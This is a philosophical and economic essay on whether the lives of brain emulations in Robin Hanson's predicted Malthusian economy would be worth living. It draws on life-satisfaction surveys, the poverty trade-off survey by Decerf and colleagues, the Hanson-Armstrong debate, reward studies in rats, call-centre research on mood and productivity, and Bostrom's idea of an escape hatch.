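The choice of neutral point matters a great deal for poor people. If someone will live another 30 years at a satisfaction of 4, those years are worth 60 points to them with a neutral point of 2, but −30 with a neutral point of 5. In the second case, it would be better for them to die now. Dupret and Plant think 5 is arguably too high because it would imply this about the substantial number of people around the world who report less than 5. They think 0 is arguably too low because then not even a life of constant agony could be bad. A neutral point between 0 and 5 avoids both results, but no theory supports it.

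Even the least satisfied site that Galbraith and colleagues visited averaged 5.1, which is above six of the eight estimates of the neutral point. By those six, the typical cash-poor villager has a life worth living, often by a wide margin. By the other two, the average life at that site is slightly or clearly below neutral.

The British samples of 79 and 128 people in the table come from *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute. 69.5 per cent of respondents chose 5 as the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. When asked where life would stop being worth living, 48.1 per cent chose 0 and another 21.5 per cent chose 1. Most of them apparently thought they could be very dissatisfied and still have a life worth living.

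These answers might mean that respondents care about more than satisfaction. A person could be dissatisfied with their life and still enjoy most days, and Dupret and Plant suggest that people may expect their happiness to be roughly neutral at a satisfaction level of 2. But the pilot study also lists reasons the answers could be misleading. Respondents may have imagined being that dissatisfied for only a while. They may have taken their families into account, though they were asked not to. Or they may have thought it wrong to say that any life is not worth living unless it is utterly miserable.

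People also interpret the scale differently, so two people who both answer 7 may not be equally satisfied. In the same pilot, 42.2 per cent took a score of 10 to mean the most satisfied they personally could become, and 34.4 per cent took it to mean the most satisfied any human could be.

Self-reports can still show that many people with little money do not place themselves near the bottom of the scale, and that they often give similar answers to richer people. They can also show where people think their own lives would stop being worth living. But we have to decide what welfare is before we can use those beliefs to find the point where life is actually neutral. If hedonists are right, for instance, people can be wrong about where that point is.

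### Would people accept poverty in return for a longer life?

Decerf and colleagues asked people to choose between a shorter life and a poorer one, instead of using satisfaction scales. They surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would keep their household below the national poverty line for the rest of their life.

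From the answers, the economists estimated the share of a normal year's welfare that someone loses by spending the year in poverty:

θ = (u_N − u_P) / (u_N − u_D)

Here u_N is the welfare of a year out of poverty, u_P is the welfare of a year in poverty, and u_D is the value of being dead, which is set at zero. If θ is 0, poverty doesn't lower welfare. If θ is 1, a year in poverty is exactly neutral, worth the same as being dead. If people care about distant years as much as near ones, they should take the drug when θ is smaller than the extra years divided by all the years they would then have left. Someone with ten years to live who can gain five should take it if θ is below 5/15, or a third.

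Only 8 per cent of people had no interest in the drug when it was free, but 53 per cent had none when taking it meant poverty. Across the whole sample, the mean estimate of θ was 0.71 and the median was 0.95. Decerf and colleagues treat anything from 0.5 to 1 as plausible and suggest 0.75 as a benchmark, which makes a year in poverty worth a quarter of an ordinary one. At the median estimate, a year in poverty is worth a twentieth of an ordinary one, so poor people's lives would literally be barely worth living.

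The survey is the best evidence for the pessimistic view. The median American respondent valued a year below the American poverty line, $16,800 per person in the survey, at about a tenth of an ordinary year or less. That is hard to reconcile with the interviews that Galbraith and colleagues conducted, in which villagers with under $1,000 a year rated their lives nearly as highly as the British do.

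The most likely reason for the difference is that most of the people choosing were not poor. They were imagining losing their home and way of life, which is different from never having had them. The estimate was lowest in Nigeria, the poorest of the seven countries, with a median of 0.64. Many may also have refused the drug for their families' sake, since the whole household would have become poor. Harm to the family was among the most common reasons respondents gave for refusing in a similar question about losing half their income. So some of their reluctance may have had little to do with how good they thought their own lives would be.

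Simple ignorance of poverty doesn't seem to explain the answers. In five of the countries, the researchers showed about a third of the respondents a picture of a household below the poverty line, and it made almost no difference. But a photograph can't show what someone gets used to after several years. The same formula implies that a person with the median θ would refuse even a drug that turned their four remaining years into 44 years in poverty. It is hard to believe that so many people would stand by that choice if they had lived in poverty and found it bearable.

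The survey also cannot show that a poor life is worse than neutral, because Decerf and colleagues assume that poverty is never worse than death. Their reason is that governments could hardly treat the death of a poor person as an improvement. They gave a θ of exactly 1 to respondents who thought life in poverty not worth living and who never accepted the drug on those terms, though some of these respondents may have considered poverty worse than death.

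The first emulations, though, may be more like the survey's respondents, who imagined falling into poverty, than like villagers who grew up poor. A copied lawyer would remember her original's salary, house and marriage, and would have to adjust to the loss. She would mostly lose free time and people she loves, since comfort would still be cheap.

### Were most past lives worth living?

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson tries to reassure readers by pointing out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and still are for a billion people. This is reassuring only if most of those lives were worth living. If they were, and if emulations would escape the hunger and disease that made those lives hard, then emulations' lives should be worth living too.

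In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, a commenter whom another participant addresses as Robin objects to comparing emulations with slaves. Most people who ever lived were poor, he writes, but a typical poor person's life was not like a slave's. The discussion also quotes Hanson, who advises anyone who recoils from the idea of emulations as our descendants to look first at what the emulations themselves would enjoy and take pride in. His reason is that foragers despised the lives of farmers, and farmers despised the lives of industrial workers.

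Caplan thinks the appeal to history offers no comfort. He imagines telling middle-class American parents that their child will earn a subsistence wage, and says they would feel worse if he added that nearly every animal and most humans have had the same fate. No doubt they would, but their reaction shows only that subsistence is much worse than what they had hoped for, not that the child's life would be bad.

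A stronger reply is that many past lives were probably not worth living. Nobody surveyed medieval peasants, and modern surveys include only people who survived long enough to answer them. *He Shall Laugh*, a book chapter on how people get used to their circumstances, discusses why our ancestors weren't miserable all the time, given that children's graves were once commonplace and that even President Calvin Coolidge's son died from a blister on his foot in the 1920s, despite the best medical care in the world. Adaptation may explain how parents who had buried several children could still find life good, but it didn't help the children who died. If a child who died of a fever at the age of two experienced more suffering than pleasure, then many past lives may have been bad even though most adults were content.

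Past subsistence lives that were bad because of infant death or fever are weak evidence against Hanson's view, because emulations would have no infancy and would not die of fevers. The bad lives that emulations could most easily share are those of slaves and forced labourers, whose misery came from other people, so Caplan's worry about brutal employers still stands.

Emulations might also lack many of the good things in past lives. The same commenter says that most poor people in history were not employees. A peasant who worked a family plot had some say over the pace of the day, and often worked beside a spouse and children. An emulated lawyer would have set tasks, a deadline and perhaps no free evenings. So the history of human poverty supports the claim that poverty by itself need not make life bad, but emulations would be poor in a new way.

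### Are our own lives only slightly better than neutral?

All of these comparisons assume that ordinary life in a rich country is well above neutral. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubts this in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living* (2004). The usual evidence for the assumption is that people regard an early death as a harm, rarely kill themselves and would generally rather be conscious than not. Ryberg answers that biological drives and attachment to unfinished goals can explain all this, even in people whose happiness hardly exceeds their suffering.

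Torbjörn Tännsjö (2002) argues in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* that a vast enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Part of his argument is that we misjudge what lives barely worth living are like. Thomas Søbirk Petersen (2006) reports in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* that Tännsjö thinks the lives of affluent people in developed countries are not very different from such lives.

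If Ryberg and Tännsjö are right that even most privileged people have lives barely worth living, then describing an emulation's life that way is less gloomy than it sounds. But their view also implies a greater risk that an emulation's life would not be worth living. A copy starts with its original's temperament and memories but loses most of its leisure and perhaps its family. If the original's life was only a little above neutral, a fairly small loss could push the copy's life below it, unless freedom from illness and pain made up the difference.

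Petersen doesn't accept that ordinary lives are so close to neutral. He imagines a privileged man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis for chess and darts, which he likes much less. The man's welfare has dropped significantly, yet it seems absurd to say that his life is no longer worth living, so his welfare must have been well above neutral before. Tännsjö replies that disabled people he has spoken to say they adapted and their lives became different but no worse. Petersen grants that this is often true. But when he taught philosophy at a day centre for people with mental illness, the students he talked to said that their lives were significantly worse than before they fell ill and still worth living.

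Petersen's students are a better example than the golfer because they had lived both before and after the loss. If they were right about their own lives, an emulation's life could be much worse than its original's without being bad. Ryberg could still reply that the will to live had biased their judgement.

Petersen also points out that "barely worth living" can describe each day or the whole life, and the difference is unusually large for emulations. Suppose a human lives for 80 years and each day is worth one point, just above neutral. The whole life is worth about 29,200 points. A short-term copy that lives for one wonderful hour, at a rate of 100 points a day, has a life worth about four points. Judged by its total, the copy's life is barely worth living, although every minute of it is far better than anything the human experiences. We could avoid this result by counting the years the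 copy remembers as part of its life, but then if a thousand copies were made on the same morning, we would count the happiness of their shared childhood a thousand times.

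## If emulations want to live, does that show their lives are good?

We could try to avoid the dispute about the neutral level by asking emulations whether they are glad to exist. Hanson predicted in 1994 that most of them would quickly come to "value life even when life is hard or short", because as wages fell, only people who felt that way would keep copying themselves. He added that the heavily copied emulations wouldn't regard their poverty as bad. Their choices would show that they preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents today prefer having children to the money and leisure they could otherwise have.

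*Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson describing a future that might hold far more creatures "who consider their lives worth living". We can conclude that their lives really are worth living only if we assume that they are good judges of this, or at least that few of them would want to go on with a bad life.

Bryan Caplan makes that assumption about humans, although he dislikes the future Hanson describes. On Econlib, he argues that almost everyone says they are glad to be alive and that their behaviour confirms it. Life has virtually "free disposal", he writes, meaning that people can easily end it, yet suicide is incredibly rare. The economists Case and Deaton put the American rate at 12.6 per 100,000 when they wrote. But they say only that suicide should reveal the most extreme unhappiness, and a life can be worse than neutral without being that bad.

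### Unhappy emulations that love life

In 2012, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson's forecast could come true in a world of "unhappy life-loving uploads". Competition would select for emulations that wanted to live, whether or not their lives were good, so they could all want to live and still be miserable. He was also troubled by how many emulations the market would delete against their wishes.

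Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living. Since Armstrong presumably valued his own life, he must see himself as a rare exception, and might doubt whether his existence justified all his ancestors' suffering. Hanson suggested that someone with this view would mostly want to stop change, to keep people very like him in charge. On deletion, he said any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly enough, but that this doesn't mean individuals would often feel terror at the prospect.

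Armstrong answered that he would have preferred past lives to be better "rather than there were more of them". He said he did not want to stop change and would welcome a future with more excitement, freedom and fun. To avoid the Malthusian future, he would give up mathematicians, men, academics and any copy of himself. He saw no need to decide whether his ancestors' suffering had been worth it, because, he argued, a moral theory only has to be consistent about choices that are still open.

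Neither Hanson nor Armstrong settled whether wanting to live is evidence of a good life. Someone can think that most past lives were worth living and still want future lives to be better, so Armstrong didn't need the gloomy view of history that Hanson attributed to him. But by saying which future he preferred, Armstrong moved away from his own objection that the emulations might be wrong about their lives.

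The comparison with our ancestors raises a problem for Armstrong, because evolution also shaped the human will to live. According to an essay in Sapiens, suicide to escape one's own pain "could only be severely disadvantageous" in evolutionary terms. If selection makes an emulation's will to live worthless as evidence, ours may be worthless too. That is a reason to trust Caplan's argument about humans less, but it doesn't make emulations better judges of their own lives.

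### Anna refuses to be switched off

Suppose Anna, the lawyer who dreads every working day, scores 5 for each of her four free hours and −2 for each of the 12 hours she works, for a total of −4 a day. Her clan offers to switch her off painlessly, and she refuses. A hedonist who trusts these scores has to conclude that her life is bad, but a defender of Hanson's inference has to treat her refusal as a reason to doubt that conclusion.

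She might want to live without liking her life. Wanting and liking usually go together, but neuroscientists have separated them in rats. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, gave rats a light-sensitive protein in the central amygdala, a part of the brain that helps determine what an animal pursues or avoids. A laser then activated the cells there whenever a rat went within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks.

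Rats without the working protein touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock just as the other rats did, which suggests it still hurt, but they soon went back. They even climbed over a block to reach the rod. When the researchers left the laser off, seven of eight rats approached and touched the rod less than half as often.

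For at least some of the rats, the pleasure of the laser is a poor explanation for why they took the shocks. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) let rats turn on the laser without any shock, and about 40 per cent of those with the relevant kinds of stimulation never did. Yet those same rats had taken around 14 shocks a day from the rod, compared with fewer than two for the control group.

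Something similar may happen in addiction. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, addicts increasingly want a drug without liking it more. Their enjoyment need not fall, and there is little evidence that it usually does. So even if Anna once liked her life as much as she wanted it, her desire to live could have grown while her enjoyment stayed the same.

Wanting a metal rod is very different from wanting to live, and the rats needed a laser to want it. The experiments show that an animal can work hard to get something that hurts it, but not how often this happens in an ordinary brain. Anna is a particular worry because lenders need her to keep working and have no direct stake in whether she likes it.

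Fear is a more ordinary explanation for her refusal. *My attitude towards death*, an online essay, distinguishes avoiding death out of fear from avoiding it out of love of life, and describes the two as feeling very different. If Anna is only afraid, her refusal shows how she feels about dying but is very little evidence that her daily life is good.

Even if Anna is right to refuse, it may have been a mistake to create her. A life is worth continuing if the person living it has good enough reason to go on, and worth starting if it would be good to create someone to live it. Anna may want to finish a case or stay with the friends on her team. These are reasons to keep her going, but if she had never existed, she would have had no case to finish and no friends to stay with.

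A 56-year-old translator who joined Armstrong and Hanson's discussion felt this difference. The translator had boring work, a husband and cat they loved, and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die. But if someone proposed creating another person to live the same life up to that point, the translator would ask, "Why on earth would you want to do that?"

Humans build up reasons to continue living over the years, but a copy has them as soon as it wakes up, because it remembers the original's friends and plans and shares the original's fear of death. Anna could have found her life worth continuing in its first second, before anything good had happened to her. Hanson's own definition of a life worth living, "better to have existed than not", is about whether a life was worth starting, and her refusal doesn't show whether hers was.

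It also matters how Anna came to have her preferences. People form adaptive preferences by adjusting their desires to what they can get. Informed preferences are the ones they would have if they understood their alternatives properly. If Anna has stopped wanting free evenings because she knows she'll never have any, her contentment with a 12-hour day is adaptive. But if she vividly remembers her original's evenings and would still choose the law, her preference is much closer to informed.

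Anna is better placed than many poor people to make that comparison, since she remembers being better off. But her memories may not be enough if someone has tampered with her values. Hanson mentioned that developers could use something like drugs or even torture on an emulation, see what it then wanted, and start again from an identical copy until they got the values they were after. He didn't advocate this, and he suspected that human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary. If developers had made Anna this way, her refusal would be evidence that they had kept trying until they got an emulation who would refuse, rather than evidence that her life was good.

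Ordinary selection, by contrast, can change what a population wants without changing anyone's mind. If Anna's original always thought a hard life was worth having, Anna's view is as much her own as anyone's. She may still be wrong about her welfare, but we can't dismiss her opinion as resignation. There also seem to be limits to how far people resign themselves to poverty. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view some others have of life on very little.

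How much Anna's refusal matters depends on what welfare is. For a hedonist, her day stays at −4 even if her refusal is fully informed. Someone who thinks a life is good if a well-informed person would choose it over no life should give her refusal much more weight, provided it is informed and isn't just a refusal to die.

### What would be better evidence?

Suppose every emulation had a legal right to end its life painlessly. The share who used it should be better evidence than human suicide rates, because a human who wants to die may fear pain or a failed attempt. If almost none of a billion workers used it, Caplan's argument would look quite strong.

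However, people differ in how much misery they will put up with. Let w be the welfare Anna expects from a typical day, and t the daily misery she would accept rather than die. Leaving aside her duties to other people, she stays if

w ≥ −t

so her staying shows only that her days are no worse than −t. If t is close to zero for everyone, an unused exit is good evidence that nobody's life is far below neutral. But suppose half the lawyers have a t of 3 and the other half have a t of 40. On days that total −4, the first group leaves, and copies of the second group take their jobs. From then on nobody leaves, even if work gets worse and each hour scores −3, which brings the day down to −16. An hour of work would have to score below −5 before anyone used the exit again.

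This filtering could start in the laboratory. Hanson expected that early models with faults, for example in how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. Engineers would presumably treat this as a bug and revise the model until the behavior stopped. Their changes might fix the emotions or only remove the wish to die.

Emulations' willingness to die could also make their lives look worse than they are. Short-term copies have to end on schedule, so selection may favour people who hardly mind ending. For example, a thousand copied lawyers might end their lives at six o'clock after a pleasant day's work. This is also a problem for Armstrong's argument, because employers who use short-term copies have no use for workers who want to stay alive no matter what. In Hanson's market, employers mainly need people who are willing to start another hard life, and some of those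 people may not mind much when it ends.

Whether emulations want more copies of themselves is better evidence in one respect, because it bears on whether their lives are worth starting. Anna knows from experience what a copy's days would be like. If she would pay to have another Anna, even though she wouldn't profit from it, she probably doesn't think those days are bad.

But only emulations that want copies get them, so after enough rounds nearly everyone will want copies, however unpleasant life has become. Some may not care how the copies feel. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* points out that egoists who don't identify with their copies might agree to copying with few or no assurances about what happens to the copies, and suggests that we could already find many such people today. An egoist who gets a share of a copy's wages has a reason to want more copies whether or not they are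 happy.

The rarer willing people are, the more this distorts the evidence. Another commenter there argues that if large numbers of people would accept low-wage copies, it wouldn't take much selection to find them. Suppose 500 of the original 1,000 contract lawyers would make copies that earned $15,000. The resulting workforce would be fairly ordinary people, and we could give their opinion of their lives about as much weight as we give anyone's. In the earlier example only Ruth and Tom would do it, which is closer to what Hanson expects. The lawyers who refuse may have something better to do, so their refusal doesn't prove such a life is bad. But theirs is the only opinion we have from people the market hasn't selected.

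Asking people who had tried both ways of living would be better still. Researchers could take newly scanned people, before any lender had chosen among them, and give each a month of leisure and a month of 12-hour workdays, in random order. They could then offer to pause each person through the next working month, evenings included, with no loss of pay. Someone afraid of dying could still accept, because a pause isn't death. If Anna accepts, that is good evidence that she expects the month to be worse than nothing. If she declines, she may enjoy her days more than we thought, though she might only want to see her friends or take the credit for her work.

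This evidence would also become unreliable if lenders acted on it. They would copy the people who refused the pause, and after a few rounds everyone in the trial would refuse. Competition might also favour people who really enjoyed their work, in which case the refusals would reflect good lives, but we couldn't tell from the trial which had happened. To keep the answers useful, researchers would have to keep choosing new people at random and ensure that nobody's answer affected whether they were copied.

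### Bostrom's escape hatch

Even if the right to leave is poor evidence that lives are good, it could still stop bad lives from going on. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill, muscles aching and gasping for air. The next break, which will also be the runner's death, is more than 49 years away, and the runner wishes never to have been born. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but he says we don't know that it won't happen. He therefore thinks "some sort of escape hatch" into oblivion could be desirable, in case the quality of life sank permanently below the level at which it would be better to stop existing. He also sees great value in ensuring that somebody or something could intervene if the world went badly wrong.

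Bostrom doesn't say in this passage who would operate the hatch. An outside authority might be too slow. At a thousand times human speed, the runner's 49 years would take about 18 days of ordinary time, so an inspector who took a month to investigate would finish after the runner had died. A short-term copy's hour would last less than four seconds. Emulations this fast would need to be able to open the hatch themselves.

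Hanson describes something similar, for a different reason. He suggests that emulations might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct on command, or if anyone broke in, because thieves could otherwise steal a mind and enslave copies of it. The same device would help against a brutal employer. An employer who knows that workers can end their lives at any moment has a reason to keep those lives good enough that they don't want to.

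However, that point is −t, which may be far below neutral. Bostrom places his hatch at the level where an emulation would rather be annihilated than go on, but one with a strong enough will to live might never think it had reached that level. The runner on the treadmill wishes never to have been born, but might still refuse to die. The market could have selected the people who most need the hatch because they were reluctant to use it.

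Copying can also undermine the right to leave. Suppose Anna has had enough by noon and switches herself off. Her employer then starts a copy stored that morning, which doesn't know about her decision. It works until noon, reaches the same conclusion and switches itself off. If this happens a thousand times, the copies will together have lived through months of misery, even though each was free to leave and none suffered for more than a few hours. To prevent this, the right to leave would have to include a right to stop the employer from restarting the same copy, or at least to tell the next Anna why the last one left.

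## Would competition select for happy workers?

Employers would choose which emulations to copy by their output, so the quality of most lives would depend on what kind of person produces the most. The profession would fill with copies who rarely want to leave if that person is like Ruth, who enjoys contracts, but with copies who dread every working day if that person is like Anna.

### The case for happy workers

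The emulations in *The Age of Em* sound more like Ruth. Hanson expects them to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Based on what productive people are like now, he predicts that they will tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and extraverted, and that few will be neurotic. People like that usually report being happier than average. An optimist could therefore argue that the copies should be happier than we are, because employers will copy the most productive people and productive people tend to be happier.

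Hanson also defends the long hours. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he has known quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers, and that their lives seem "no less than half as worth living" as average ones, and often far more. If average lives are well worth living, lives half as good are worth living too.

Productive people could be happier because happiness improves their work, because success makes them happy, or because good health helps with both. Employers gain from having happy workers only if happiness itself improves the work.

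### Does happiness make people work better?

Competition would sometimes select for happy workers. In three kinds of experiment, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (*Happiness and Productivity*, 2015) made randomly chosen people happier and then paid them by results for a task. In one, people watched a comedy clip and then added up numbers. Across the experiments, the happier people produced about 12 per cent more. A fourth study found that people unhappy after a bereavement or a family illness produced less.

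Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, looked for the same effect in an ordinary job. Every Thursday for six months, they emailed 1,793 sales workers at the British telephone company BT and asked them to click on one of five faces to show how happy they had felt that week. Workers sold more in happier weeks, but good sales might have caused the happiness. The researchers therefore looked at changes in happiness linked to the weather. BT's 11 call centres take calls from all over the country, so rain outside one of them can make its staff less happy without changing what customers want to buy. Comparing centres within the same week, the researchers estimated that one extra point of happiness on the five-point scale raised sales by about 24.5 per cent.

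That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 45 per cent. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) gives the published result as about 12 per cent per point on a 0-to-10 scale, where a point is a smaller step.

Happier staff handled calls faster and turned more of them into sales, but didn't work longer hours. The gain was largest, at around 32 per cent, when persuading existing customers to upgrade or renew, and there was no detectable gain when selling phone and internet lines. A good mood might therefore improve an emulated lawyer's work much more if the job is negotiating than if it is checking clauses.

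*Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in nine American call centres, where workers could report each day whether they felt frustrated, exhausted, so-so, good or unstoppable. To measure the effect of mood, the researchers used rain and the results of local sports teams, since a defeat the night before lowers people's mood. A one-point improvement in mood reduced the calls a worker handled by 0.9 to 1.3 an hour, from an average of 7.1. Cheerful workers spent more time off the phone, and they didn't spend longer with each customer or leave customers more satisfied.

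Coviello and colleagues think pay explains the difference. Most of the workers they studied earned a fixed wage, and good mood did less harm, or even helped, when more of a worker's pay depended on results. At BT, 70 per cent of the sales staff could earn a large bonus. But this explanation fits BT's figures badly, because bad weather seemed to hurt sales more among the BT workers who had no such bonus. The difference between measuring sales and measuring calls doesn't fully explain the results either, since BT's happier workers also got through calls faster.

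If pay is the explanation, the optimists have a stronger case, because Hanson expects emulations' pay to depend more on performance than ours does. A short-term copy would have no time to spend a bonus, but it might care about earning one for its clan.

These studies also give some indication of how people feel at work. About 70 per cent of the American answers were "good" or "unstoppable". At BT the most common answer was the unhappiest of the five faces, and the average was 2.6 out of 5. If a happier worker sells a quarter more, BT had a strong commercial reason to make its staff happier, but in most weeks it evidently failed to do so.

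Giving workers fewer calls to make them happier may not even have been in BT's interest. Bellet and colleagues found that when a worker answered twice as many calls in one week as in another, their happiness fell by nearly 0.2 points. If each point of happiness changes sales by 24.5 per cent, that drop would reduce sales by about 5 per cent. Suppose that sales otherwise rise in proportion to calls. Someone who made 25 sales a week would then make between 47 and 48 after their calls doubled, instead of 50. An employer who cared only about sales would double the calls, even though it made workers less happy. So even if happiness makes people more productive, competition can still make them less happy.

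### Enthusiasts and addicts

The call-centre studies tracked changes in the same person's mood, but employers of emulations would be choosing between people and would want those who could work 12 hours a day. In Fortune (2015), the psychologist Adrian Furnham divides people who work such hours into enthusiasts, who want to work, and addicts, who feel they have to. He thinks happy, well-adjusted workaholics exist but calls them "rather rare".

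Researchers tend to use "workaholic" for people who are addicted to work. EnterpriseAM reports that the behavioural scientist Toon Taris regards working overtime out of dedication as a sign of an engaged worker, while the psychologist Malissa Clark counts an inner compulsion to work and bad feelings during time off among the warning signs of workaholism. The word has suggested a craving from the beginning. *Workaholism* (Taris and de Jonge, 2023) traces it to a 1947 joke in a Toronto newspaper, which promised to help sufferers back to "happy idleness".

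Hanson's engineers may mostly be enthusiasts, in which case they are little evidence about addicts. An employer who looked only at output might not be able to tell the two apart. Suppose both work 12 hours and have four hours free. Using the earlier scores, an enthusiast who rates each working hour at 2 and each free hour at 5 has a day worth 44. An addict who feels little at work and scores those hours at 0, but rates each free hour at −2 because of guilt and restlessness, has a day worth −8. A short-term copy of the addict that ended when the work did would avoid those bad free hours.

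Some of Hanson's readers raised the same doubt. One commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the most important question was whether workaholics enjoy their work or use it to cope with something else. Another suggested that many workaholics are trying to rise above other people, which would be difficult for someone with a billion clones. An emulation might still have the original's ambition but no chance of satisfying it.

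Bryan Caplan expects selection to go further than Hanson admits. Writing on Econlib (2016), he expects employers who copy only a tiny hand-picked group to choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who are content to serve. Such people might be perfectly happy, so this is more an objection to Hanson's claim that emulations would be recognisably human than to the claim that their lives would be good. But as Hanson told Horgan, even they would keep most human desires, including those that no longer serve any function.

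### Which mood would owners choose?

Bostrom thinks arguments from how people feel today are largely irrelevant to how emulations would feel. An emulation's owner could change its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so its surroundings would be poor evidence of how it felt. In the economy he is considering, the owners of capital would choose emulations' moods to get the highest return. Emulations' happiness would then depend on which moods made them most productive in their jobs.

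An optimist could still argue from history that if people in most times, places and occupations have been at least moderately happy, then moderate happiness has presumably been useful to human minds and might be useful to minds like ours in future. Bostrom grants that this argument has some force. But happiness may not help modified emulations in virtual offices, even if it helped hunter-gatherers on the African savanna.

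He then suggests a reason it might not. Among our ancestors, cheerful people seemed healthy, well regarded and confident of the future, which may have made them more popular. Evolution could then have made us more cheerful than we need to be to get things done. If so, the emulations' happiness might depend on whether cheerfulness still impressed others.

Cheerfulness might even make workers less productive. Bostrom suggests that happy people may use more energy than gloomy ones, and that they may be more prone to creative leaps, which most employers would not want from most workers. The most productive attitude in most jobs might be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes. He uses the example of a runner on a treadmill who wishes never to have been born to show how bad sustained full effort could feel.

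Bostrom says twice that he is claiming only that we don't know this scenario is false. He also describes the opposite case, in which the best state of mind for most work is "joyful eagerness". Emulations might then work on mountaintop terraces or beside blue lagoons, free from illness and bad smells, and their era could be close to paradise. He finds no compelling reason either to expect that outcome or to rule it out.

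The evidence on mood at work partly fits both views. BT's staff gained most from happiness when they had to win a customer over, as we would expect if cheerfulness works by impressing people. But the people in the laboratory who did more sums had nobody to impress, so that can't be the whole explanation. The American workers who stayed on the phone when their mood was worse look a little like Bostrom's sullen worker. One explanation Coviello and colleagues consider is that low spirits make people expect the worst when they are uncertain, and so work harder. None of the three studies tested anything like the most productive mood a brain can sustain.

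If a good mood does make workers more profitable, employers could provide it cheaply. In *Book Review*, a review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander describes an emulation much like Hanson's plumber, except that it is always on holiday while its thousand daily copies cheerfully do a full day's work. The cost of one holiday, spread over a thousand workers, is negligible. But an employer could copy a frightened worker just as cheaply. If lawyers do their most careful work in the hour after a terrible warning from the boss, the boss could warn one lawyer and then make a thousand copies.

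### Why the most productive worker might be unhappy

Suppose productive people really are happier on average. Employers would not be choosing average people, so we need to know whether the pattern continues at the extremes. If happiness and productivity both follow bell curves and the relationship is the same throughout, there is a simple answer:

h = r · p

In the formula h = rp, p is how many standard deviations someone's productivity is above average, h is how many standard deviations above average we should expect their happiness to be, and r is the correlation between the two. If r is 0.3, we should expect a lawyer who is three standard deviations above average in productivity, roughly the best in a thousand, to be 0.9 standard deviations happier than average. An employer who instead chose the happiest lawyer in a thousand would get one about three standard deviations happier than average.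 On these assumptions, selecting for productivity also selects for happiness, but only weakly.

The correlation between happiness and productivity may not hold for people who become emulations. Success makes people happy partly through money and status, and a brilliant lawyer would lose both if thousands of equally brilliant copies were earning subsistence wages. Illness makes people both unhappy and unproductive today, but no emulation would be ill, so that part of the correlation would disappear. A rare trait that makes people more productive but miserable would barely affect a survey of ordinary lawyers, yet it might be common among the very best.

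For example, suppose a lawyer's output depends on two traits, enjoyment of the work and fear of making mistakes:

contracts per day = 10 + enjoyment + 2 × fear

Enjoyment is the score for a typical working hour, after allowing for how unpleasant the fear is. As before, everyone works 12 hours and has four free hours that score 5 each.

| Lawyers | Enjoyment | Fear | Contracts per day | Welfare per day |
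|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and 598 like her | 2 | 1 | 14 | 44 |
| 400 who are bored | −2 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Anna | −2 | 4 | 16 | −4 |

A survey of these 1,000 lawyers would show that those who enjoy the work produce about 40 per cent more than those who don't. Enjoyment does help, since each extra point adds a contract. But employers would copy Anna, and competition between her copies would lower the price of a contract until 16 contracts a day just covered the $12,000 a year it costs to run one of them. At that price Ruth would earn $10,500 a year and couldn't pay for her hardware. Average welfare would fall from about 25 points a day to −4.

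An employer who selected for contentment would hire Ruth and lose an eighth of the output. A firm in a comfortable economy might easily accept that loss, but in a subsistence economy it would go out of business.

Anna wins in this example only because no lawyer in it has both her fear of mistakes and Ruth's enjoyment of the work. A lawyer with both would draft 20 contracts a day and replace Anna and Ruth. Such a lawyer may well exist among billions of humans, unless being that afraid of mistakes always spoils the enjoyment. Hanson's prediction that emulations won't be neurotic assumes that people like Anna are not the best at their jobs. He may be right about work that needs judgement and cooperation with colleagues. I am less confident about a copy that exists for only an hour and spends it looking for errors in a contract, and short-term copies would do most of the work.

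### After leisure

After choosing the best humans to emulate, employers would keep looking for improvements. Some of what makes the emulations' lives bearable exists only because human brains need it. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute, so workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks. If someone found a way to prevent the fatigue, the breaks would no longer increase output.

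Alexander imagines emulations going on to lose their leisure. Hanson thinks many of the most productive emulations might agree to have their sexual desire suppressed, and Alexander expects this to happen almost at once. He imagines changes that work like stimulant drugs coming next. A worker who began to wonder about philosophy while drafting a contract would get a bigger dose, until its mind could no longer wander.

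He admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working 18 hours a day because employers selected them for it. He objects anyway, writing that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his and he would defend them. He is also unsure what it would mean for the workers at the end of this selection process to be conscious, since they would be doing nothing interesting with their consciousness.

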